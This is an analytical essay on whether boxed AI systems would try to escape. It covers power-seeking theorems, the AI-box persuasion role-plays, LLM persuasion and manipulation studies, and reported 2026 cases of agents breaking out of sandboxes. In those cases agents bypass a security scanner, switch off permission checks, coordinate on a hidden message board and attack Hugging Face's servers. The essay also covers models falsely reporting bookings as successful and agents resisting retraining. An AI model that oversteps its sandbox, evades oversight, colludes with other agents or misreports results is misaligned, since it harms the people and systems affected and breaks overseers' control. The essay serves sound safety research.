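V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't influence it. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, because the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher.

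To show what "most" goals favour, the proof starts with any reward function and reassigns its rewards among the states in every possible way. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, with something extra. So whenever a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes going right the best choice. Each function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many functions favour right as left. Similarly, agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because it is only one of many states where they could end up.

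Suppose an AI's options outside its box include a copy of every option it has inside, and more. If escape were certain to work and the AI couldn't return, the same count would favour leaving. But because a real attempt may end in shutdown, the two sets of options no longer match in the way the proof requires, and the odds matter again, as in the puzzle example. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their condition hard to meet, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

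Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. If these were the only results, this support for the motive premise would depend on a maximizer.

### The same count without a maximizer

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its example uses the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches him. Going left means death, and going right leads to either an apple or a cherry. If the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible utility functions. The table shows how three kinds of agent act under each one.

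| Value of death, apple, cherry | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Death | Cherry | Death or apple |
| 10, 0, 5 | Death | Apple | Death or cherry |
| 5, 10, 0 | Apple | Cherry | Death or apple |
| 5, 0, 10 | Cherry | Apple | Death or cherry |
| 0, 10, 5 | Apple | Death | Apple or cherry |
| 0, 5, 10 | Cherry | Death | Apple or cherry |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases. So does the minimizer, which always seeks the worst outcome by its own utility function. The satisficer picks at random from the outcomes that pass its threshold. It is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance in the other four, so its average survival rate is also two thirds. An agent that chose at random from all the outcomes would have the same rate. All four agents tend to survive because two of the three possible outcomes leave them alive.

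Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this retargetability. A decision rule takes some setting θ, such as a utility function, and gives the probability p that the agent ends up in a certain set of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from a set A to a set B if a single rearrangement φ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

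In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death and B contains the two fruits. For the maximizer, φ can swap the values of death and the apple. An agent that was heading for death because death had the value 10 now heads for the apple. Swapping death with the cherry works too, and the two swaps never produce the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n such rearrangements exist, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. If there were a thousand matching outcomes outside a box for each one inside, at least a thousand settings would favour leaving for every one that favoured staying.

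They prove this for satisficers, for agents that choose better options more often but not always, and for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The result fails for a rule they call "stubborn", which picks death whatever its settings are. For the same reason, the theorem wouldn't cover a system that stayed in its box whatever its settings were. It also wouldn't cover the routine for getting around obstacles, which ignores the value of outcomes. That system tries to leave anyway, because retargetability is only one of several sources of escape attempts.

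The theorem can apply to heuristic systems indirectly, through their training. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. That policy may be a set of habits with no utility function. The theorem's counting argument still applies if developers can get different habits by changing the reward and most rewards produce habits that lead the system out of its box.

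Their test case is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that AI systems long found difficult because it rarely gives rewards. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the reward could not retarget it to later rooms. An algorithm that explores well enough to find a sword in a later room can be retargeted, because swapping the sword's reward with that of a key in the first room makes it leave. They speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, the motive premise partly depends on ability, since a system that never finds the way out in training can't learn the habit of taking it. They thought the agents of 2022 posed no danger of this kind because those agents could not learn such complex behaviour.

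### Does "most" mean "likely"?

Counting reward functions shows how a system will probably behave only if its reward function is chosen more or less at random, and developers don't choose one that way. Turner and colleagues concede this, but reply that a reward function that avoids bad power-seeking may be hard to write even for developers who try.

In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the possible rearrangements put a crime at the top, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal. He argues that an AI that learns values from reasonably good training data is in a similar position.

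This is a good objection to treating the theorems as forecasts, but it assumes that training reliably steers a system away from the bad rearrangements, which people who worry about boxing doubt. As evidence that it does, Thorstad reports that he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every human cancer to find a cure faster, and that it refused on sensible moral grounds. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent does when an obstacle keeps it from finishing a task.

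Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how a default tendency can matter even if training can remove it. Developers would need to be confident that they had trained the tendency out before they first deployed a system, and they can't be if aligning AI is hard. Tarsney is unsure whether aligning AI is hard.

Thorstad's second objection concerns how the theorems divide the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every other room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would go, developers have an easy way to make them safe. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would notice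 that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and treat them as one. In that case, we can predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states in a model. By the same reasoning, dividing a box's interior into a million identical rooms would not make the box attractive to an agent.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense by putting itself in a better position to save them. This objection weakens the case against boxing less, because the motive premise requires only that the system tries to get out. The single-failure premise has to show that the result would be a disaster.

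Gallow tests the thesis differently, by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. She is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, her liking for each is as likely to be above the average as below it, and her view of one outcome gives no information about her view of the rest. She can also care about how she reaches an outcome. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculation to take over the world.

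He proves that in a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. If a boxed Sia could only stay or make one attempt to escape, with no later choices, there would be a 50% chance that she would prefer the attempt, whatever its odds of success.

If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution and she has three or more options, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an option leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An option with a certain outcome scores 1, and an escape with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71. Sia's expected utility for a high-scoring option varies more from one draw of desires to the next. Such an option is therefore more often the worst available, but also more often the best, which gives Sia a mild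 bias against uncertain escapes.

Two more biases appear when one choice leads to another. Sia tends to protect her present desires, because a future self with different desires would choose differently. She may therefore resist keepers who want to shut her down and retrain her. She also tends to prefer options that give her more choices later. In Gallow's example, she is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she waits the other four. If there are more choices outside a box than inside, this bias favours leaving.

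Gallow warns that this bias is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she lives, choose again. Random desires will usually lead her to play, because more of the possible futures follow from playing. Gallow uses this example to show that the thesis exaggerates the drive for self-preservation, but it offers little reassurance to anyone trying to keep an AI in a box. An escape attempt can be the same kind of gamble, with a risk of shutdown but many more choices if it succeeds.

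Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. Replying to critics online, he defended his account of rationality as standard expected utility theory. He thought critics should object to his probability distribution over desires instead, and asked anyone who did to propose another.

Tarsney's theorems partly answer both sceptics. He draws utility functions at random, as Gallow does, and finds that power is useful for most final goals. But we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, and in those cases the result doesn't help predict what the agent will do. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It would therefore help predict the behaviour of a superintelligence with a clear path to control, but would help little with a weak system that has only a narrow way out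 of its box. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". For agents that don't maximize it, the formal support comes from Turner and Tadepalli, and is open to Thorstad's objection about counting.

### Must a capable agent become a maximizer?

Satisficers and heuristic systems can behave differently from maximizers, but that would hardly matter if every sufficiently capable agent turned into a maximizer. The main argument that capable agents would do this uses a thought experiment called a money pump.

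Suppose a system prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then an apple for the carrot and a penny. The system accepts each trade and ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies. The trader can repeat this until the system runs out of money.

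Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the full argument, which he traces to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It relies on four conditions, or axioms, on preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. The fruit trader breaks this rule.
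- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C, provided the chance of C is small enough. It will refuse if that chance is large enough.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both become part of a gamble with the same chance of some third result.

A mathematical theorem shows that an agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The argument's other premises are that an agent that breaks any of the conditions can be led into a guaranteed loss, and that a capable AI would not let this happen to it. The conclusion is that a capable AI will behave like a maximizer.

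Bales thinks this argument fails. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, only something weaker. An agent that will never risk C, however small the chance, will pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk of it. The agent gets something it wants for the penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed, though paying may look foolish. If C is leaving the box without permission, such an agent refuses every gamble on escape, whatever the odds and the prize. It is not an expected utility maximizer, and no known money pump works against it.

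The philosopher Elliott Thornley has attacked a different part of the argument, the assumption of completeness, which says that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday at the sea against one in the mountains, and that taking a pound off the value of either doesn't settle the matter. It might swap the sea for the mountains, and then the mountains for the sea minus a pound, which would be a sure loss. The agent can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the sea, it refuses the sea minus a pound, and it still doesn't have to rank the sea against the mountains. In 2023 Thornley argued on such grounds that no money pump of this kind forces an advanced AI to have complete preferences. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, while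 Thornley asks whether the AI will actually decide by maximizing. An agent that couldn't rank life inside its box against life outside would have no need to make sacrifices to escape, though its preferences wouldn't stop it from leaving.

Bales also doubts that capable agents will remove every weakness that a money pump could use. Company boards vote by majority, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Two of three directors may prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because money pumps are rare or because voting has other benefits. To run a money pump, a trader must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods. A fraudster can cheat even a perfect maximizer by giving it false information. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world also takes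 an impractical amount of computing.

The remaining argument supports only a tendency toward maximizing. Bales expects pressure for competence to push AI systems in that direction, mainly in situations that they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. An unguarded exit from a box may not be such a situation. Researchers have also measured coherence in language models, but that is a separate matter that no theorem about trades can settle.

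### A maximizer of what?

Bales points out that even if the argument had worked and all capable systems maximized expected utility, we could predict almost nothing from that, because the utility function could be anything. Even the fruit trader counts as a maximizer if it values a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. A system that sits in its box forever maximizes a function that gives 1 to sitting there and 0 to everything else. In the puzzle example, the agent was a maximizer with and without the cap, and whether it tried to escape depended only on the cap.

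In 2026, people on AI safety forums began discussing which utility functions a useful system needs. The dangerous maximizer has a utility function over the state of the whole world and will do whatever increases its utility. An AI can be useful without that, because its utility function can cover its own actions as well as their results. For example, a trading system could get a utility of 1 for doing what a pure profit-maximizer would do when that is legal, and 1 for making no trade when it isn't. It would be as good at legal trading as the profit-maximizer it copies. Chess programs are already far better than any human within a narrow scope. They consider only legal moves and never try to win by hacking the opponent's computer.

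Such systems are harder and more expensive to train than unrestricted ones. A developer can score a trader's profits every day, but may wait years for a court to rule on whether a trade was legal. One crude solution is to train an unrestricted system first and then train a second one to imitate it within the rules, which would cost about twice as much. The unrestricted system would need a box in the meantime, and if it is already capable enough to break out, the second one comes too late. Judging whether an action is acceptable also gets harder as the systems become better at deceiving people. A company racing its competitors may not want to spend the extra money.

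Limiting the actions a system considers also works only if people know what those actions can do. The Super Mario player that Babcock and colleagues describe presses only the game's ordinary buttons, but bugs in the game could still let it run its own code. Chess offers no obvious way to do this. A coding agent's permitted actions include writing and running programs, so limiting it to those actions rules out much less.

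## Can an AI talk its way out without planning to?

Even an AI with few permitted actions can usually talk to someone, and talking is one of the two classic ways out of a box. The best-known evidence that an AI could talk its way out comes from role-plays between people. The players who succeeded wanted to get out, though none of them was a maximizer. Chatbots have since won people's loyalty without any known plan to do so, but nobody has shown that such loyalty would be enough to get an AI out of a box.

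### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky began his role-plays in 2002 to answer supporters of boxing who couldn't imagine any words that would make them release an AI. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Both let Yudkowsky out of the box, even though he had promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in.

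The players had agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game, and says he had already followed its rules for the AI player. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may be illogical, drop out of character, or simply refuse for two hours.

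The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a tiny factory, even though a real AI could use one to escape.

Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and can't consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of every test, so if the AI player offers a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper can't claim that it killed the patients.

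Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that the experiment was meant to prove people wrong when they said nothing could convince them. Two days later he told the list that he wouldn't publish the transcripts because readers would say they wouldn't have fallen for that argument, and would go on believing they were safe.

### Later games

People then began to offer him thousands of dollars to play. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, an essay about these games, Yudkowsky writes that he checked whether they could afford to lose the money, then played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. All he has revealed about his method is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

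Others tried to repeat his wins. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the forum user Tuxedage describes two games from 2013. In the first, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper and persuaded the AI player, Fjoelsvider, to stay in the box. In the second, Tuxedage played the AI against SoundLogic, an experienced gatekeeper who had never lost and put the chance of losing this time at no more than 10%.

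Tuxedage had researched SoundLogic's opinions and personality and prepared a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail. There would be time for seven or eight at most. Tuxedage planned to press them so fast that SoundLogic couldn't consider them carefully. SoundLogic gave in before Tuxedage had used the strongest ones. When another user later asked whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic said it didn't.

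Tuxedage then lost two games played for much more money. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had negotiated the right to decide what was true in the imagined world, which took away some of the AI player's best moves. The other stayed anonymous and had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts. Both gatekeepers said they had come close to losing. Tuxedage later wondered whether gatekeepers who had paid hundreds of dollars might tend to overrate the experience.

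*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is the most informative account because it includes most of the log. pinkgothic, a keen text role-player who expected to lose, needed a reason for the character to want to leave. pinkgothic chose a simple desire to escape confinement, having no paperclip-maximizing goal or plans for the world to draw on, and played from inside a closet to get into the mood.

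The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had put the AI's chance of winning at zero and spent most of the session waiting for time to run out. The AI finally won by arguing that keeping a thinking being in near-total isolation is cruel and would gradually damage its ability to think. Its keepers could repair the damage by restoring it from a backup, but it couldn't know whether they had already done so, perhaps many times. It begged Tarwedge to say that this was its first life. Tarwedge ran out of replies and released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes.

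A friend who reviewed the game accepted the result, but pointed out that the players had agreed on a backstory in which competent people had built the AI. That may have made the gatekeeper more willing to trust it.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. Datawitch had thought that only a superintelligence could win as the AI.

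| AI player | Gatekeeper | What a release cost the gatekeeper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Release |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Release |
| Yudkowsky | Three others | Thousands of dollars each | One release, two refusals |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Nothing reported | AI player conceded |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Release |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | Refusal |
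| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | Refusal |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Nothing | Release |
| Ra | Datawitch | Nothing | Release |

The table omits three of Tuxedage's games, which bring that player's record as the AI to three wins and three losses.

### What the games can show

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they don't show how often such persuasion would work. But they do refute the claim he was arguing against, since an ordinary human changed the minds of several people within hours, even though they had been sure that nothing said to them could do so.

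The players were self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine losing, and Tuxedage picked the highest bidders. Gatekeepers who win easily have little to write about, and several are known only from comments on other people's reports. One reader of Datawitch's account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that they could hold out, and predicted that nobody would accept. Another pointed out that when the log is secret, a gatekeeper could have agreed to report a loss to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

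Gatekeepers seem less likely to give in when more money is at stake. In the table, the gatekeeper gave in five times out of six when $40 or less was at stake, but only once in five when hundreds or thousands of dollars were. The one who gave in at the higher stakes later reported having tried to be indifferent to the money. The sample is small, and the higher-stakes games differed in other ways too, such as Alexei's special rule. Still, a real gatekeeper with a possibly dangerous AI would have far more to lose than $750. A real AI would also have more to offer, such as a cure for cancer that might work.

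In every game the AI player was a human who wanted to win, so the games all involved a persuader with a goal. But that goal was closer to a satisficer's than a maximizer's, because a release at the end of the fourth hour counted as much as one in the first minute, and no result counted for more than release. The winners also made mistakes that an ideal planner wouldn't. Tuxedage abandoned a promising line of argument halfway through for an improvised one that SoundLogic thought much weaker, and pinkgothic let the main argument slip out at the start out of nervousness.

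### Persuading without a model of the listener

The games leave open whether a persuader has to work out what the listener thinks. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with a new game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about their effects. The target lacks four of the nine facts. It will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns a particular two of those four, but a different proposal if it learns all four. The persuader therefore needs to know what the target values and what it has already heard. In one version of the game the persuader can see this information, and in the other it has to ask for it.

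In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. When people played the targets, o3 persuaded them more often than human persuaders did, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric can take the place of reasoning about the listener's mind.

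So an AI may persuade people without planning as carefully as Tuxedage did. But the researchers had told o3 which proposal to promote, so it still had a goal even though they had removed one kind of planning.

A study described by the business school MIT Sloan comes closer to persuasion without a goal. In it, 72 consultants from BCG tried to check GPT-4's answers to a business problem, and the harder they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answers. A learned routine of justifying challenged answers would be enough to explain this. If a gatekeeper questioned a heuristic system's request for internet access, the system might defend the request in the same way, whether or not it had any use for the internet.

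### People who took the system's side

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot system he was testing for offensive language, was a person. He published a conversation in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off. He also arranged for a lawyer to talk to it and took its case to the press. Google replied that its reviewers had found no good evidence for his belief. It put him on leave and later dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

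This looks a lot like pinkgothic's winning argument, except that no person was playing the AI. Lemoine raised the subject himself by asking whether LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A system trained to produce plausible conversation can give a moving answer to that question without wanting anything, because human writing is full of characters who fear death. In a 2015 comment on pinkgothic's account, one reader predicted that an AI would only need to be intelligent enough for people to accept it as sentient, and that somebody would then let it out.

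Lemoine's job was to look for faults in LaMDA, but he broke his employer's rules on its behalf. He didn't let it out, and nothing suggests that he tried to copy it to another computer.

Three years later, a much larger group of people defended a model. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm and flattering manner, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some of them describing their loss as grief, and within about a day OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying customers. GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026.

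The campaign didn't require GPT-4o to organize anything or to remember one user while talking to the next. Users had formed attachments in separate conversations, and the removal gave them all the same grievance at once. Bringing GPT-4o back was a much smaller step than releasing an AI from a box, because the model had already been on public sale for more than a year and OpenAI gave up very little by selling it again. But OpenAI did reverse a decision to switch a model off because people who liked the model asked for it back.

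### Learning to please

Training may produce this kind of attachment. Many developers adjust their models according to how users rate the answers, and people don't always give the highest ratings to the answers that serve them best. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become extremely flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery.

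Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the same process under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on the approval of simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking a trip. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Some claimed a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users who believed this gave good ratings.

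In one variant, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognize those users from the conversation and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a developer who sampled a few conversations would probably miss the manipulation. Adding safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation more subtle in others.

Training selected whatever raised approval, without anyone telling these models to manipulate people. The result may be a heuristic system with one routine for users who show signs of vulnerability and another for the rest. The optimization happened during training, and the model need not optimize anything when it talks to a user. For the same process to produce pleas for release, users would have to reward them. That is plausible for a companion chatbot whose users enjoy feeling needed, but much less so for a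 coding tool.

### How far conversation moves people

In the largest persuasion trial of 2025, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, almost 77,000 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings after the conversation with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have left much earlier and still been paid. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26 points.

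Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Adapting the message to the individual added little. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

One of the training methods doesn't require either model to have persuasion as a goal. The language model writes several possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, scores the text of each and picks the one most likely to persuade.

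AI systems have outperformed humans at persuasion in recent experiments. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. They chose the promoted answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 60% of the time when it was a person paid for success. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites a newer result by Hackenburg's group in which AI systems also outperformed expert persuaders who had a financial incentive.

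Datawitch expects a real gatekeeper to be worse off than a player, because the job would mean eight-hour shifts instead of one long evening. The quiz study gives some reason to doubt this, because people complied less over repeated rounds once they had seen that the model was unreliable. A gatekeeper who can check the AI's claims may therefore grow more resistant with time, but the rules of the AI-box game forbid such checking.

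Most of these trials can't show whether persuasion needs a goal, because the researchers supply one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also gives the model a covert goal, with or without instructions to use manipulative techniques. But it measures how often the model uses these techniques separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. That distinction matters for a boxed system because constant manipulation might have no effect, while a single sincere-sounding statement might persuade someone.

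No published trial seems to have put a language model in the box and human gatekeepers outside it. The closest experiment is *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), in which language models played both a prisoner and a guard in 2,000 conversations. The prisoner tried to persuade the guard either to grant an extra hour in the yard or to let it escape, and guards granted the hour much more readily. How models behave as guards in a role-play is weak evidence of how people would behave, but people would probably also grant the smaller request more readily.

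### From an opinion to a release

Shifting opinion on a political question by 16 points falls far short of persuading a gatekeeper to release an AI. The participants had no duty to resist, lost nothing by agreeing, and didn't have to do anything afterwards. A gatekeeper starts out firmly refusing, and a partial change of mind isn't enough for a release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that gatekeepers' readiness to release an AI is normally distributed with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 20, and that a gatekeeper releases the AI only if their readiness is above 90. About one in 100,000 would release it without any persuasion. If conversation adds 16 points to everyone's readiness, the share rises to about 28 in 100,000. A laboratory with one gatekeeper is still almost certainly safe. But if a million users each talked to the system and had the power to release it, about 280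 would do so, instead of 11, even if the system never tried to find them.

A release is in one respect easier to get than a lasting change of opinion, because the gatekeeper only has to agree for a moment. SoundLogic, for example, had a change of heart too late to affect the outcome.

Persuading one person may also not be enough, since others can overrule the decision or notice what is happening. Levy and colleagues report that in a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to press an open-source project to accept malicious code, and vigilant people stopped it.

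Having several gatekeepers can make release less likely or more likely, depending on how many of them must agree. Suppose each of five gatekeepers has a 50% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the chance of release is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If any one of them can open the box alone, the chance is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, so adding gatekeepers under that rule makes release much more likely. Yudkowsky listed both arrangements as possible variants of his experiment but didn't have time to try them.

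Assuming independence is optimistic, because people who work together tend to find the same arguments convincing. Suppose that one time in five the AI happens to make a plea that persuades everyone, and that otherwise each member gives in independently with probability 0.375. Each member is still persuaded half the time, but the chance that all five agree is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^5, or about 21%. Choosing members with different backgrounds, and not having them all read the same conversation, would lower that chance again.

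None of these calculations includes the system's motive, so they give the same result for a maximizer that chose its words to get free, a chatbot that learned to please, and an incoherent system that asked for release one day and not the next.

Restricting a system to narrow outputs also works regardless of the system's goals, and it may work best against unplanned persuasion. LaMDA could not have moved Lemoine with answers of "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and a model that persuades by piling up factual claims could not fit them into a multiple-choice reply. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worry that short answers could still carry a hidden message, but this applies only to a system that has a message to hide and uses the same code from one answer to the next.

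## What were the agents that broke out of sandboxes in 2026 trying to do?

The agents were mostly trying to finish a task or get credit for one. They got out through software, without having to persuade a gatekeeper, and their developers have published enough to test the motive and ability premises on real systems. Investigators found no agent in these cases that wanted freedom for its own sake.

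### An hour to post a result

One agent escaped to submit its work. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model found a real improvement but had conflicting instructions about where to post it. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, while the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so it looked for a weakness, found one after an hour, and posted the result. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but six later record-setting entries cited it.

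Earlier models had given up on this step. OpenAI says they were less persistent and didn't find a weakness. The two are hard to separate, because a model that stops after five minutes might have got out in sixty. The ability premise therefore depends on how long a system keeps trying as well as on how clever it is. Developers train models to keep trying because hard problems require it, and this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

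The model was open about what it was doing. In another task, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and said so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. An agent with secret plans of its own would have had a reason to hide the workaround.

Some of the agent's actions served no clear purpose. When something it had been using disappeared, it explored other machines, and OpenAI could see no good reason for most of this. It also started a second agent with the permission checks switched off, to reach a tool that it could have used with the checks on. A routine that looks for another route whenever something is in the way would produce such behaviour more readily than carefully weighing costs and benefits would.

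### An exam with impossible questions

The largest escape happened during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, the flag, as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

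METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated what followed. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces it to tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw could not yield the flag. Agents given these tasks searched for another way to get it. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software installation service that all the sandboxes shared, and began leaving one another messages there. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

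About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents until July 20. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

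Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

A standing wish to escape would have affected agents with easy tasks too, since they had the same sandbox and shared service. The pattern fits a motive that arises when a task can't be done honestly. It doesn't show whether the agents were maximizing, because on an easy task a maximizer can earn full marks honestly and an agent with a routine for getting around obstacles has none to get around, so neither has a reason to cheat.

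The number of agents helped them find a way out. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one by itself. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If they share a message board, they can all use what one agent finds. In the real case, one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face on the open internet and posted them for the others, and a different agent later became the first to run its own commands on the company's servers. The usual argument for the ability premise is about a single brilliant mind. These agents also needed great skill, and they used previously unknown software flaws, but no one agent had to do everything.

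### Why they attacked when they had the answers

By the time of the attack, the agents no longer needed to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat that let them work out the flag for any task.

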